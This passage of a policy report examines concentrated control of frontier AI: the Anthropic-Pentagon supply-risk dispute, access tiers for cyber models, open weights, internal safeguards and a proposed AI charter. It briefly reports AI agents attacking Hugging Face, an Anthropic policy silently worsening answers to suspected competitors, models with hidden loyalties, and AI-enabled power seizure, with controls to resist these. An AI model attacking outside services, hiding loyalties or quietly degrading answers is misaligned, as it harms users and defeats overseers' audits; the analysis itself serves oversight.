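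The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and the California injunction still blocks the wider boycott.

The majority's evidence looks weak. Steptoe reports that the majority relied partly on a case where Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had examined an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

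National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government may now be able to use this law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. That could include other AI companies, since nearly every commercial model refuses some requests.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed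 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Who was restraining whom?

Anthropic's supporters see it as a supplier that refused to help the state abuse its power. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI to spy on Americans or build fully autonomous weapons. Both limits are relevant to the third route to a coup. A soldier can disobey an order to fire on a crowd, and a police force has too few officers to watch everyone, but AI could remove both obstacles. Until Congress writes rules for these uses, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few restraints on them.

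The government's supporters see a company overruling an elected government, even though voters cannot remove its chief executive, Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of technology that military missions depend on.

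The government's most troubling evidence is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Such a call could leave a commander waiting during a missile attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael has also publicly described the restrictions as broader than the court record supports, saying on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

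The government's side is right that elected officials should write these rules. Terms of service are a poor substitute for law, because a company can change them whenever it likes, and in this case Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was following them. But a refusal to sell is hardly a veto when the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose one of them. Trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor went much further, and it showed other developers what might happen to them if they refused.

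Having few suppliers makes both dangers worse. If only one company made an adequate model, its terms would bind the government, and the government would have much more reason to force the company to comply.

### Who gets the strongest cyber models?

The Pentagon's dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, but tiered access also lets a company choose who becomes a customer. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency was among the users. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so part of the department was apparently using the newest model from a supplier it had labelled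 a security risk.

There are good reasons to limit access to such a model at first, because a thief could use it to find the same flaws a bank would. RUSI accepts this but asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those left out. So far, each company decides for itself, and the industry has no common standard. OpenAI's identity checks for its cyber programme provide no basis for giving one power company access before another. A rejected applicant can ask the company to reconsider, but has no obvious outside body to appeal to.

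According to RUSI, even security researchers who have been given access to a model complain that they do not understand what type of access they have or how much freedom it gives them to test the model. Without published criteria for granting access, outsiders would also struggle to show that a host had favoured its investors or largest customers.

Trump's executive order of June added a tier of access above all the others. Developers who take part give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. Officials can use this time to warn software makers about flaws before criminals find them, but intelligence agencies could also keep a useful flaw secret and exploit it. This is a mild form of exclusive access, but few people outside government can see what officials do with it.

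Developers have commercial reasons to cooperate, because a government that trusts a company may buy from it. They may also be afraid to refuse. RUSI notes that a company with a supply chain designation has little leverage to turn down a "voluntary" request. The EU's AI Office can also demand access, but under a published law that states the purpose of that access.

### Are a few controllers easier to hold to account?

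Supporters of central hosting argue that oversight is manageable because a regulator has to deal with only a handful of frontier developers and can bring most of them into one agreement, as the White House did in September. They also argue that responsibility is clearer. Once OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it was clear which company was responsible. If a stranger had run a modified open-weight model on rented machines, investigators might never have identified the person.

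But accountability also requires someone willing and able to penalize the companies, and a government that depends on a few suppliers may hesitate to do so. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with the company collapsed. The companies' influence over licensing rules is another form of capture.

Governments can also capture companies. RUSI argues that, without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone with the US government, which makes it easier for officials to shape what the company offers. A shared standard would give developers a stronger basis for refusing.

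A host can also use its power in ways customers cannot see. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when users seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, which they could do only because people had found out about the policy. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company believed the decision was its to make.

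Having fewer controllers also means fewer opportunities for someone to use a frontier model to try to take power. Suppose each controller has a 2 per cent chance each year of falling under leaders who would try this. With one controller, an attempt would happen about once every 50 years, and with five, about once every ten. If a sole controller's attempt would succeed half the time, having five controllers is safer only if each attempt has less than a 10 per cent chance of success.

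That is possible if the other four have models nearly as good and help to resist, but much less likely if one company is a year ahead. Having five companies also does little to stop a coup by the head of a government that can command all of them, as the US government might command the leading American developers.

Spreading control over frontier models can protect against a seizure of power while increasing other risks, such as attacks with biological weapons. Four careful companies cannot undo an attack that someone planned with a fifth company's model, so extra controllers mostly add chances for a mistake. The effect of spreading control therefore has to be judged separately for each danger.

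### Do open weights disperse power?

Publishing a model's weights spreads control more widely than adding a few hosts, because it frees users from any host's decisions. But companies and governments with more chips can still do more with the same model.

A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could in principle run about 8,600 copies of Kimi K3 at once, if each copy used 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends. A university running one copy would have the same model but a tiny fraction of the capacity. That difference hardly matters for translating documents, but it matters a great deal for searching thousands of networks for flaws or replacing the staff of a ministry.

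The owners of the largest data centres also have the best chance of training the next model. Konwinski, who wants more openness, acknowledges that universities essentially cannot work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, that would give academics access to frontier-scale computing. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes it would find methods they overlook. Such a commons would probably do more to spread expertise than to balance the companies' power.

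Open weights can even strengthen a government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a state that holds a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, because no supplier can take it away. The paper exaggerates when it says that open models have reached the frontier, since they trail it by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but its point about control still holds. With a good enough open-weight model, the Pentagon would not have needed Anthropic's agreement, and its engineers could have tried to train away any refusals.

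Citizens may have mixed feelings about open weights, which let a dissident use a model without going through a host that cooperates with the government, but also let the government use a model when a host refuses to cooperate.

### Dividing control inside companies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider.

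A developer could start by requiring approval from two people on different teams before anyone changes a model's training goals or removes its safeguards for internal use. It could record each approval in a log that the chief executive cannot edit. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would then need an accomplice and would leave a record. Anthropic already keeps a tamper-proof log of staff access to some stored conversations.

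These measures have limits. Both approvers may answer to the same boss, and a log helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept in September could read the logs if their terms cover internal models. Secret loyalties are harder to detect, because a model might reveal one only in circumstances no tester thinks to try. Auditors would need the training records, which OpenAI did not give METR when it investigated the July attack.

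### Publishing the rules for access

Published rules would be easier to introduce. A host could state who qualifies for its restricted models, reply within a fixed time, give reasons for a refusal and let an outside panel hear appeals. It could still keep details of unfixed flaws secret. The government could let a congressional committee inspect its classified threshold. It could also state whether officials must report the flaws they discover during early access.

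These measures would make ordinary favouritism much easier to see and give a company some protection when an official asks for a quiet exception. They would not stop a leader prepared to break the rules.

### Separating models from infrastructure

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would change the structure of AI companies. Broadband Breakfast describes it as an outline, not yet a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies. Charters would need renewal every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

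The separation rule addresses a conflict of interest, since Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, reseller, investor and competitor. Jayapal would make Amazon choose between infrastructure and models, and would ban cross-ownership. The rule could also make exclusive access harder to hide. Google can train and run a model in its own data centres on chips it designed, but under the rule a developer would have to rent machines from another company, which could refuse to serve it.

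However, separation would not create new developers, and it could make existing ones more dependent on a concentrated cloud industry. A cloud company that no longer sold its own models would have less reason to disadvantage other developers, but it could still cut off a developer or raise prices. Separation would work better if cloud companies also had a duty to serve all developers on equal terms.

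Jayapal would also put a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each company's board. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was meeting its safety duties. An executive who hid a dangerous internal project would then risk prison, which is a stronger deterrent than a promise. The new board members could also help if they had a right to see internal models and enough votes to affect decisions.

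Other parts of the framework would give politicians new leverage over AI companies. Federal inspectors could order a company to shut down its systems, and a majority in Congress could threaten the charter of a company that criticized it. The Pentagon dispute makes such abuses easy to imagine. Published grounds for refusing a charter, expiry dates on shutdown orders and a quick court hearing would reduce the danger. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal requirements, so companies could not escape them by staying on good terms with the president.
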